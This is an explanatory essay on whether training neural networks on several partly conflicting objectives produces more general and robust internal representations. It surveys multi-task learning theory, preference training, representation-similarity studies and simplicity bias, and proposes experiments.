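# Do Diverse and Partly Conflicting Training Objectives Produce More Robust Internal Representations?

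## What does the question mean, and how could it be tested?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers choose an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters until that quantity stops improving. Many networks train on more than one objective. A car's vision system learns both to outline objects and to estimate distances. A chat assistant learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to give answers that people prefer, and some of these objectives partly conflict.

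One hypothesis is that training on diverse and partly conflicting objectives gives a network internal features that are more general and harder to disrupt, because narrow tricks cannot meet many differing demands. If the demands concern good behaviour, that behaviour should then carry over to situations that training never covered. This carry-over is why the hypothesis matters to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

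A loss is an objective that training minimizes, and it usually measures error. The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input, and a feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes in a usable form. A photograph's raw pixels contain the information that a cat is present, but not in a usable form, because no simple sum over the pixels will extract it.

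We can't determine a network's internal representation from its outputs alone. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw exactly the same picture and found that their individual neurons build it up in radically different ways.

### Several objectives in one network

Multi-task learning is the standard way to train one network on several tasks. In the common architecture that Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe, a shared encoder turns each input into a representation, and a separate module for each task, its head, turns that representation into an answer. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of the losses:

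$$c_1 L_1(\theta_{sh}, \theta_1) + c_2 L_2(\theta_{sh}, \theta_2) + \dots + c_T L_T(\theta_{sh}, \theta_T)$$

Here $\theta_{sh}$ denotes the encoder's parameters, $\theta_t$ the parameters of the head for task $t$, and $c_t$ the weight the designers give that task. Combining several objectives into one number this way is called scalarization. Only one loss acts on each head, but all of them act on the encoder, so the encoder is where objectives can help or interfere with each other.

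Two objectives are compatible when a step that improves one does not worsen the other. They are in gradient conflict when their gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, so that a small step in the direction that most improves one worsens the other. They form a true trade-off when no available model can fully satisfy both. Gradient conflict describes a single moment in training, and two objectives can conflict for thousands of steps on the way to a model that satisfies both. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a well-known method for removing gradient conflict in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, but they write that conflict is not harmful on its own. They attribute the damage to conflict that coincides with very unequal gradient sizes and a sharply curved loss.

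The Pareto front gives a precise definition of a true trade-off. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss values that such models reach. If the front is a single point, one model is best on every objective, but if it is a curve, moving along it lowers the loss on one objective and raises it on another.

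Whether two objectives conflict, and so whether the front is a curve or a point, depends on the network as well as on the tasks. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, show that in linear networks with at least as many hidden units as tasks, every task reaches its own optimum at once and the front shrinks to a point. With fewer units, the tasks compete. The front also shrinks to a point in non-linear networks that are wide enough. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, saw this change in very small networks trained on pairs of tasks, with a hundred runs at each size. No run brought its losses close to zero with three hidden units, but 53% did with four, and all did with seven or more.

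If training stalls at a point where the weighted gradients cancel out, the objectives have not necessarily reached their limit, because in a neural network such a point need not be Pareto optimal (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A lopsided result may also come from the weighting rather than from the conflict between objectives. Hu and colleagues give a case of three tasks sharing one hidden unit in which no choice of weights reaches the model that balances all three. In *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues argue that a fixed set of weights can do well on the total while badly harming individual objectives.

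### A two-case example

Suppose that the right output is +1 in case 1 and −1 in case 2, but the model must output the same constant, $a$, in both cases. Its squared errors are $(a-1)^2$ and $(a+1)^2$. Between −1 and +1, raising $a$ moves the output closer to the right answer in case 1 and the same distance further from it in case 2. The total error is lowest at $a = 0$, where each case has an error of 1. Setting $a = 1$ would reduce the error in case 1 to 0 but raise the error in case 2 to 4. This is a true trade-off because every value of $a$ from −1 to +1 is Pareto optimal.

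Now suppose the model also receives a signal $c$, which is +1 in case 1 and −1 in case 2, and outputs $a + bc$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, both errors are zero. Gradient descent finds this solution from $a = b = 0$. The two losses push $a$ in opposite directions and cancel, but both push $b$ upward, so the net update changes only $b$, the parameter that multiplies the signal.

With a fainter signal, the gradients can conflict without a trade-off. If $c$ is only +½ or −½, the two gradients at the start are $(-2, -1)$ and $(2, -1)$, about 127 degrees apart, and under equal weights they stay at that angle throughout training. Yet with small steps both errors fall at every step, and both reach zero at $b = 2$.

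So conflict can push a model to represent what distinguishes the cases, but only if the input reveals the difference and the output heads cannot resolve the conflict on their own. If each case has its own head, one head can always output +1 and the other −1, and the encoder does not need to represent anything.

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this example in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*. They trained networks to classify images of a blob by its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Both tasks used the same output, and a cue in the input indicated the context. All the networks learned to encode the context, but what else they encoded depended on the size of their initial weights. Networks that started with small weights suppressed the irrelevant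 coordinate in each context and represented the two tasks along perpendicular directions. Networks that started with large weights kept both coordinates in both contexts and learned up to ten times faster, but they were less robust to noisy inputs.

This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but with a large qualification, because the same data and the same conflict produced two quite different representations, only one of them robust. Conflict between tasks still seems to matter. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes a comparison of recurrent networks in which tasks that required different responses to the same stimulus led to structured, task-specific representations, while tasks without that demand led to unstructured ones. Learning was also easier for these networks in one respect. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans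 and neural networks* objects that modelling work of this kind often gives the network an unambiguous context signal, which a learner in the world would have to discover.

### Measuring generality and robustness

The quickest way to test a representation is with a linear probe. Researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its internal activity to predict some property of the input. High accuracy means that the relevant structure is what *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) calls "linearly accessible".

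That turns out to be a low bar. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, built a simulation in which two hidden coordinates generate every input, and probed networks for those coordinates. An untrained network with random weights passed almost perfectly once it had about a hundred units. With enough random features, nearly any smooth property of the input is there for a linear classifier to find. They therefore also ran the prediction backwards, from the coordinates to the network's activity, to see how much of that activity the coordinates explain. The answer was about 20% for wide random networks, 78% for a trained one, and 99% for one trained with an added penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe gave both trained networks a perfect score. (The penalty on large weights is, as it happens, a second objective.)

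Full fine-tuning, the more practical test, means training all of a trained network's parameters further on a new task and measuring how well it does. But this changes the features being tested. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear head on frozen features, across ten datasets with a shifted test set. Full fine-tuning scored higher on data like the training data (85% versus 83%) but lower on shifted data (59% versus 66%). They attribute this to fine-tuning changing the features only along the directions in which the new training data vary. The head then fits the changed features and works poorly on other kinds of input. A network can therefore score badly on shifted data because the test damaged good features.

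Researchers can measure a model's behaviour directly by testing its accuracy on shifted data and its resistance to adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs altered within a set limit to make the model fail. These measures are the closest to what users care about, but researchers cannot tell from a bad result whether the encoder or the head caused it.

Other measures assess the structure of the representation. Disentanglement scores, for example, measure how well separate factors of the input, such as an object's size and colour, are kept to separate directions. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the common scores on artificial encoders whose true quality they knew, and every score failed in at least one ordinary setting. One gave a perfect rating to an encoder that had lost nine of ten factors. A high score also does not reliably predict usefulness.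 *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) found that scores correlated with performance on later tasks for some image datasets, but barely or not at all for others.

Similarity between networks is a more indirect sign. If networks with different starting points or training arrive at the same representation, that representation may be general. The popular measure CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. In benchmark tests reported in *From Layers to Networks* (2026), the correlation between CKA and the similarity of the networks' predictions ranged from −0.20 to 0.52, depending on the architecture and data. *ReSi* (2024), the source of that benchmark, found that most other similarity measures were also inconsistent. The link to robustness varies by dataset too. *Revisiting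 the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that networks that resist adversarial inputs resemble one another on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but show no clear pattern on other datasets. Two networks can also resemble each other because they share a flaw.

For aligned behaviour, robustness can also mean persistence, or how well trained behaviour survives hostile prompts or later harmful training. A tester might count how often attack prompts succeed, or how many steps of harmful fine-tuning it takes before a model stops refusing. Persistence is different from generality, because a refusal habit could be very hard to remove and still fail to appear in response to an unfamiliar kind of request.

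These measures can disagree and all be correct. A representation can contain information that doesn't dominate it, and even information that does dominate it may be lost in further training. A claim of "more robust representations" therefore needs a named measure, and preferably more than one.

### How preference training works

Much of the evidence on aligned behaviour comes from language models trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established this approach. Human raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people to choose the better of two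 answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model (the policy) so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

The reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns a difference in scores into a probability, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes as:

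$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%. The training loss for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If half the raters prefer each answer and the reward model has no information about who is judging, the average loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, which is the same result as the constant model at $a = 0$.

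Reinforcement learning then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty discourages large changes to the model. Even the simplest preference training therefore has two objectives, and they usually conflict, because the answers with the highest reward are rarely the ones the starting model would have given.

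*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the policy that best balances reward and drift has a known form: the starting model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

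$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model. The loss falls as the ratio $\pi/\pi_{ref}$ for the winning answer grows relative to the same ratio for the losing answer.

### Three links and an experiment

The hypothesis is that more constraints leave fewer solutions, that those solutions use more general features, and that such features make aligned behaviour generalize. Each of the first two claims could be true even if the next one is false.

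Adding constraints leaves fewer solutions almost as a matter of logic, provided that some solution satisfies them all. In a true trade-off none does, and training returns a compromise, which in the two-case example represents nothing about the input. The claim that the remaining solutions use more general features is empirical, and the blob experiment already shows two networks solving the same conflicting tasks with different features. The step from general features to aligned behaviour is the largest. The fine-tuning results show that good features can go unused once a head trains on narrow data, and a language model might represent honesty well and still give dishonest answers.

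An experiment on the first two links would hold data and compute fixed and vary only the number of objectives and the conflict between them. This is harder than it sounds, because extra tasks usually bring extra data. Hu and colleagues give the increase in effective sample size as the very reason for sharing an encoder. A workable version could use images of coloured shapes, one label per image, and a cue in every input, even where the cue makes no difference:

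| Training | More data | More variety | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 100,000 images by shape | No | No | No |
| Sort 200,000 images by shape, for the same number of steps | Yes | No | No |
| Sort 100,000 images by shape, or give the opposite answer, as the cue directs | No | No | On every image |
| Sort half of 100,000 images by shape and half by colour, with separate outputs | No | Yes | No |
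| The same, with one output and the cue | No | Yes | On about half the images |

A rule and its exact reverse conflict completely but need the same feature of the image, so this pair separates the effect of conflict from the effect of variety. The researchers would then test four and eight rules, and repeat everything at several network widths and initial weight sizes, since both can change the result.

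They would also have to check that the tasks actually conflict. Gradients from different tasks are comparable only on the same inputs. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that, in a molecular dataset, gradient alignment became a steadily worse guide to how tasks relate as the tasks shared fewer molecules. The researchers could therefore compare gradients on a small set of images that have every label and are never used for training. They could also train a separate network on each rule, to see whether the joint network does worse on that rule than the network trained on it alone. They would then test generality with a rule that no network had trained on, such as sorting by size, using probes in both directions and shifted and adversarial images.

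Testing the link to aligned behaviour requires language models. Researchers would train copies of one starting model on the same prompts and the same number of comparisons. Raters would judge by a single criterion for some copies and by several criteria, which could agree or conflict, for others. The researchers would then compare how the copies handle kinds of requests absent from training, and repeat the comparison after giving each copy the same amount of harmful fine-tuning.

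## Why might more constraints lead to more general features?

The case for the hypothesis starts from the idea that fewer networks can do two tasks than can do just one of them. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. They use the principle to explain why networks that learn to recognize objects come to resemble the primate visual system. Many networks could tell apart two simple shapes on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. They argue that any two networks that can sort the photographs probably work in similar ways.

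In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that fewer representations are competent for N tasks than for any smaller number, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possible solutions. They call this the multitask scaling hypothesis, and see the narrowing as one of three pressures that push different networks towards the same statistical model of the world. They also claim that the remaining solutions generalize better. This is the claim that matters for robust features, but it doesn't follow merely from there being fewer solutions.

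### What counting proves

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. The principle is then true by definition, and they call it a tautology themselves. *Omni-Mol* (2025), which trains one model on many molecular tasks, writes it as a theorem. If $F_i$ is the set of solutions to task $i$, the solutions to all $n$ tasks are the intersection

$$F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_n$$

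and adding a task cannot enlarge an intersection. It may not shrink it either, since a task that every remaining solution already solves removes nothing.

*Omni-Mol* concludes that a model trained on $n$ tasks will resemble one trained on $n-1$ tasks more and more closely as $n$ grows. This doesn't follow, because the variety of a set of solutions depends on how dissimilar they are as well as on how many there are. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, raises this objection to contravariance. Suppose that nine solutions are near copies of one another and a tenth works quite differently. A new task that eliminates eight of the copies leaves two solutions with little in common, so the share of pairs that differ rises from 20% to 100%.

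A small set of solutions can also contain only a poor one. In the two-case example, the model must output the same constant $a$ whether the right answer is +1 or −1. If the squared error in each case can be at most 1, $a$ must be between 0 and 2 in case 1 and between −2 and 0 in case 2, so only $a = 0$ satisfies both. Every successful training run would converge on this solution, even though it represents nothing about the input.

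Networks with identical outputs can still work very differently inside, as did the picture-drawing networks that Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a harder task guarantees more similarity between the networks that solve it. It measures a task's difficulty at each layer by the smallest number of units, $q$, that the layer must use for the network to reach a given loss. Suppose two networks solve the task, and a linear map turns the activity of one into that of the other, both at this layer and at the next. Then at least $q$ of the first network's units each match a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. In a layer of 100 units, this guarantees at least 80 matches if the task needs 80 units, but only 10 if it needs 10.

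Another theorem by Yamins and Nayebi assumes a linear match only at the final layer. If neither network has redundant units, the earlier layers also match linearly, except for a vanishingly small set of parameter settings. They leave it to future work to check whether real networks lack redundant units and whether training avoids the exceptional settings. Their theorems also compare two solutions to the same task, so they give no guarantee about a task that neither network was trained on.

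### Where generalization could come from

Huh and colleagues support their claim about generalization mainly by arguing that as the dataset grows, a model that fits it also fits the world better. This supports using more data more directly than it supports using more tasks. A better argument for more tasks requires the extra assumption that training tasks and future tasks are drawn at random from the same pool.

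A representation that fails on one task in ten has a 90% chance of passing one training task, a 35% chance of passing ten, and about a one in 38,000 chance of passing a hundred. Even with a million such representations, the chance that any of them passes all of 175 tasks is below 1%. The representations that pass every training task do well on new tasks because the training tasks were a fair sample of them. If the new tasks come from a different pool, we can't use this calculation to conclude that the remaining representations will do well, however few there are.

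Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, developed this kind of reasoning into a general theory. Baxter calls the pool an environment, meaning a probability distribution over tasks. The learner receives $n$ tasks, with the same number of examples of each, and looks for one set of features on which simple task-specific outputs do well. For neural networks, the number of examples that each task needs grows no faster than

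$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

Here $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the feature sets the learner must choose from. In a network, $a$ grows with the number of features and $b$ with the number of parameters that compute them. With $a = 10$ and $b = 1000$, the bound gives:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Total examples | Total if each task is learned alone |
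|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |

The actual bound also includes constants and depends on the accuracy required, so only the pattern matters. The tasks share the examples needed to find the features, and each task needs a small number more to learn its own output. Baxter proves a lower bound of the same form for features with yes-or-no values, so in that case the reduction in examples per task is not just an artefact of a loose upper bound.

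On the training tasks, this saving comes from pooling data, so a single task with 2,000 examples of its own would also have more than enough. For the features to work on new tasks, Baxter's theorem requires enough training tasks as well as enough examples, and more data on one task can't make up for a lack of tasks. The required number of tasks grows in proportion to the number of feature parameters, so a large network would need impractically many. Baxter suspects that this requirement is much too strict. In one experiment, features with several hundred thousand parameters were trained on only 400 Japanese characters and were still good enough to classify about 2,600 others.

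The theorem guarantees only that error on new tasks will be close to error on the training tasks. For both to be low, some available feature set must work for most tasks in the environment, and the learner must find it. The guarantee also covers only the average across tasks, so if the average loss on new tasks is 0.02, as many as one task in ten could still have a loss of 0.2.

### Why near-identical tasks add little

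Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replace the random draw of tasks with an explicit condition on what the tasks cover. They assume that the right answer on every task is some simple function of one true representation. They then ask how much extra loss a different representation would cause, even with the best possible head for each task. The training tasks are diverse, with constant $\nu$, if every candidate representation satisfies

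$$\text{worst extra loss on a new task} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average extra loss on the training tasks}}{\nu} + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance. In other words, any flaw that would badly hurt a new task must also show up in training. If the learner has $n$ tasks with $m$ examples each, and then $m_0$ examples of the new task, its excess error on the new task is at most of the order of

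$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + n\,C(F)}{nm}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{m_0}}$$

where $C(H)$ and $C(F)$ measure the complexity of the representation and of the heads. The first term is the cost of an imperfect representation, and it shrinks as the examples per task increase, even if the number of tasks stays fixed. A handful of tasks with plenty of data can therefore be enough, which Baxter's theorem does not provide for. But $\nu$ must not be tiny.

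Suppose that each head is a weighted sum of the features, so that a list of weights, or vector, describes each task. Then $\nu$ is, up to a constant, the average squared length of the task vectors along whichever direction they cover least. For two features and two tasks of length 1, separated by an angle $\theta$, it works out as $(1 - |\cos\theta|)/2$:

| Angle between the tasks | $\nu$ |
|---|---|
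| 0° | 0 |
| 10° | 0.008 |
| 60° | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.5 |
| 120° | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 |

If the two tasks are to predict an object's height in centimetres and in inches, the angle between them is zero. Together they reveal only one feature, however much data there is. At 10 degrees, the second feature affects the answers, but so weakly that $\nu$ is about 66 times smaller than at a right angle. Since the error bound falls only with the square root of the amount of data, it would take over 4,000 times as many training examples to make up the difference. Adding a hundred more tasks along the same two directions would add data but wouldn't raise $\nu$, because $\nu$ is an average.

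### Does conflict count for anything?

In the table, two exactly opposite tasks score zero, just as two identical tasks do, and tasks at 120 degrees score the same as tasks at 60. Squaring removes the sign, so the condition favors tasks that depend on different features, regardless of whether they require opposite answers.

These angles are between tasks, whereas gradient conflict concerns the angle between gradients, but the result for opposite tasks is much the same. If opposite tasks have separate heads, both losses push the encoder in the same direction once the heads have learned opposite weights. If they share a single output and the input doesn't indicate which task applies, there is a true trade-off between them. Tripuraneni and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an available model fits every task. Baxter's theorem allows it, but training error then stays high, and the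 theorem guarantees only that error on new tasks will not be much higher.

Gradient conflict adds no benefit under the counting argument either. In the two-case example, the model with a signal outputs $a + bc$. When the signal $c$ is +1 in case 1 and −1 in case 2, the solutions to case 1 form the line $a + b = 1$ and the solutions to case 2 form the line $a - b = -1$. When the signal is only +½ or −½, the lines are $a + b/2 = 1$ and $a - b/2 = -1$. The gradients conflict only with the weaker signal, but each pair of lines crosses at one point, so the second case reduces a line of solutions to a single point in both versions.

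None of these results contains a term that improves with conflict itself, but conflict could still help indirectly. It may indicate that the tasks need different features, and when tasks share one output, it can force the network to encode the cue that distinguishes them. Conflict could also change which solution training reaches. The theorems of Baxter and of Tripuraneni and colleagues cover the solution the learner finds but not how training reaches it, so this last possibility has to be tested by experiment.

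### When the assumptions fail

The argument holds only if the tasks share a structure, the training tasks cover that structure, the network is large enough to represent it, and training finds it.

If tasks share no structure, training on them together does not reduce the number of examples each task needs. Huh and colleagues accept that a system that predicts protein structure may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. They limit their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks, since a system with a narrow purpose may be able to rely on shortcuts.

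If the training tasks share a structure but don't cover all of it, a model can learn them completely and still transfer poorly to new tasks. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023), a theoretical study of models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, describes the extreme case, in which a model has unlimited data on a few tasks. The error on those tasks falls to zero, but the benefit for new tasks may remain small.

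In a network that is too small, objectives compete even if they wouldn't in a larger one, as Hu and colleagues showed for linear networks. No representation available to the small network then satisfies all the objectives. Supporters of the counting argument disagree about network size. Cao and Yamins recommend networks just large enough for the task, because spare capacity admits more solutions. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to converge more, because they are more likely to contain the best solution. To explain why a large network wouldn't learn one of its many eccentric solutions instead, they add a separate hypothesis that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the counting argument.

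Even when a good solution exists, training may produce a worse one, as it did in Flesch and colleagues' networks that started with large weights. Extra tasks would have ruled out those networks' less robust features only if the features could not solve those tasks.

A true trade-off does the most damage, because extra capacity cannot remove it. With case 1 alone, the constant model has one best answer, $a = 1$. Add case 2, give the two losses weights $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the best answer becomes

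$$a = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{c_1 + c_2}$$

which can be anything between −1 and +1, depending on the weights. Here a second objective has replaced one solution with a whole range of compromises, the opposite of what the counting argument leads one to expect.

### Do trained networks converge?

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that transferred well to more tasks had more similar representations. They also found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its representation of captions resembles a vision model's representation of the matching images. They measured similarity as the average share of an item's nearest neighbours that are the same in both representations. The scores between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, though unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with the ten neighbours and 1,024 image-caption pairs used.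 The models differed in size, data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of tasks.

Part of the apparent convergence may come from how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that many similarity scores rise with a network's width even when two representations are unrelated. Depth inflates the scores further, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, recomputed the scores, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability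 from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

That conclusion is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself make the trend in CKA disappear, so it remains unclear whether the overall geometry converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

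Experiments that vary the task directly are more informative. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that networks trained on more tasks had more similar representations. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of contravariance in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 small recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step and carry a memory forward. They made tasks harder by adding input and output channels, increasing how long a network had to remember, or adding an objective. For the added objective, networks that had to report which of two pulses was stronger also had to report by how much. This makes the task harder in Cao and Yamins's strict sense, and one network can satisfy both objectives.

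All three changes made the way activity unfolds over time more alike across networks, while the networks' weights became less alike. Huang and colleagues did not find the same effect in the geometry of the representations. They also tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training, and the errors of networks trained on harder tasks varied less from network to network. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing generalization, but it measures the spread of the errors and not their size, so fifty networks that all failed equally badly would count as perfectly consistent.

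## What features does training on a single objective leave?

To judge what extra objectives add, we need to know what a network lacks when it trains on only one. Researchers can measure this cleanly in image classification, because they can change the loss while keeping the photographs, labels and network the same. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared nine losses on ImageNet in this way.

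The standard loss is softmax cross-entropy. The network gives each of ImageNet's thousand labels a score, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The alternatives change the target or constrain the last layers. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct label slightly below full confidence. The logit penalty adds the sum of the squared scores to the loss. Cosine softmax scores labels by the direction of the last hidden layer's activity, ignoring its size.

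Kornblith and colleagues trained eight networks with each loss and tested them on eight other image collections, including foods, birds, flowers and car models. They first froze the features and trained only a linear classifier on top, then separately fine-tuned the whole network. Five of the nine losses show the pattern:

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Average on new collections, frozen features | Average after full fine-tuning |
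|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 76% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 74% | 86.3% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 71% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 66% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 48% | 85.6% |

Every alternative except squared error beat softmax on ImageNet by a small but statistically significant margin. With frozen features, softmax was best on most of the new datasets, sometimes by a very large margin. In classifying car models, it scored 60%, against 37% for cosine softmax and 15% for squared error. After full fine-tuning, all nine losses scored between 91% and 92% on the same cars. The losses had produced similar features through the first two-thirds of the network and different ones only near the output, in layers that fine-tuning changes a great deal anyway.

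Class separation explains the pattern. It compares the average distance between two images of the same class with the average distance between any two images, both measured in the last hidden layer:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{within}}{\bar d_{total}}$$

Two images of the same class are 65% as far apart as two images in general when a network is trained with softmax, but only 36% as far apart when it is trained with cosine softmax. Pulling a class together makes it easier to tell from other classes, but erases differences within it that a new task may depend on. The only dataset on which tighter classes did no harm, or even helped slightly, was one of cat and dog breeds, and 25 of its 37 breeds are already ImageNet classes.

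Cosine softmax has a temperature setting that directly controls class separation. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and cut accuracy on car models from 45% to 26%. So a network can lose general features without getting better at its own task.

All nine losses used the same labels, so this comparison doesn't test one task against several, but it does count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. The logit penalty is a second objective that partly conflicts with the first, since the right label needs a high score, and it made the frozen features less general. Satisfying the penalty doesn't require any more information about the photograph, so it doesn't train the network to keep more. When testing robustness on shifted images of the original classes, Kornblith and colleagues found much smaller differences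 between the losses.

### When one easy feature is enough

Training can also leave out a useful feature altogether. Suppose that two features of an image each predict its label perfectly, but one is easier to learn. Let $s$ be the network's score for the right answer in a two-way choice, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. The strength with which this image pushes on the parameters is then proportional to

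$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}$$

At the start, $s = 0$ and the push is 0.5. Once the easy feature has raised $s$ to 5, the push is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The harder feature still predicts the label, but there is almost no error left to learn it from.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. It also demonstrated the effect in a network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the network learned to rely on one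 coordinate. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

The best-known experiment on real images is by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions, which researchers often credit for neural networks' good performance on new data. Shah and colleagues joined pairs of pictures into single images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard architectures all reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles between images did not change the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%, so the vehicles were learnable.

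In a synthetic version, the networks relied on the simple feature, which could predict only 95% of labels, even though each of the harder features could predict all of them. The networks reached only about 95% accuracy, while networks of the same size reached 100% once the simple feature was removed. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which adds robustness as an objective, made them use the harder features.

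These tests measure what a network's outputs depend on. The hidden layers might still carry some information about the vehicles, as even random networks often do. But Shah and colleagues proved that when networks with one hidden layer are trained on a similar dataset, the weights attached to the harder feature barely move from their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for this kind of network, addressing the complaint that earlier work relied on artificial datasets and had no general definition of a feature.

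Simplicity bias isn't always harmful. If the easy feature remains as reliable in new situations, ignoring the others can prevent overfitting. If it doesn't, a second task that requires naming the vehicle would reward the network for learning vehicle features. So would a single task in which digits and vehicles are paired at random and the label depends on the vehicle, because the digit would no longer predict the label. Shah and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that training on a single objective can leave gaps in what a network learns, which either extra objectives or more varied data could fill.

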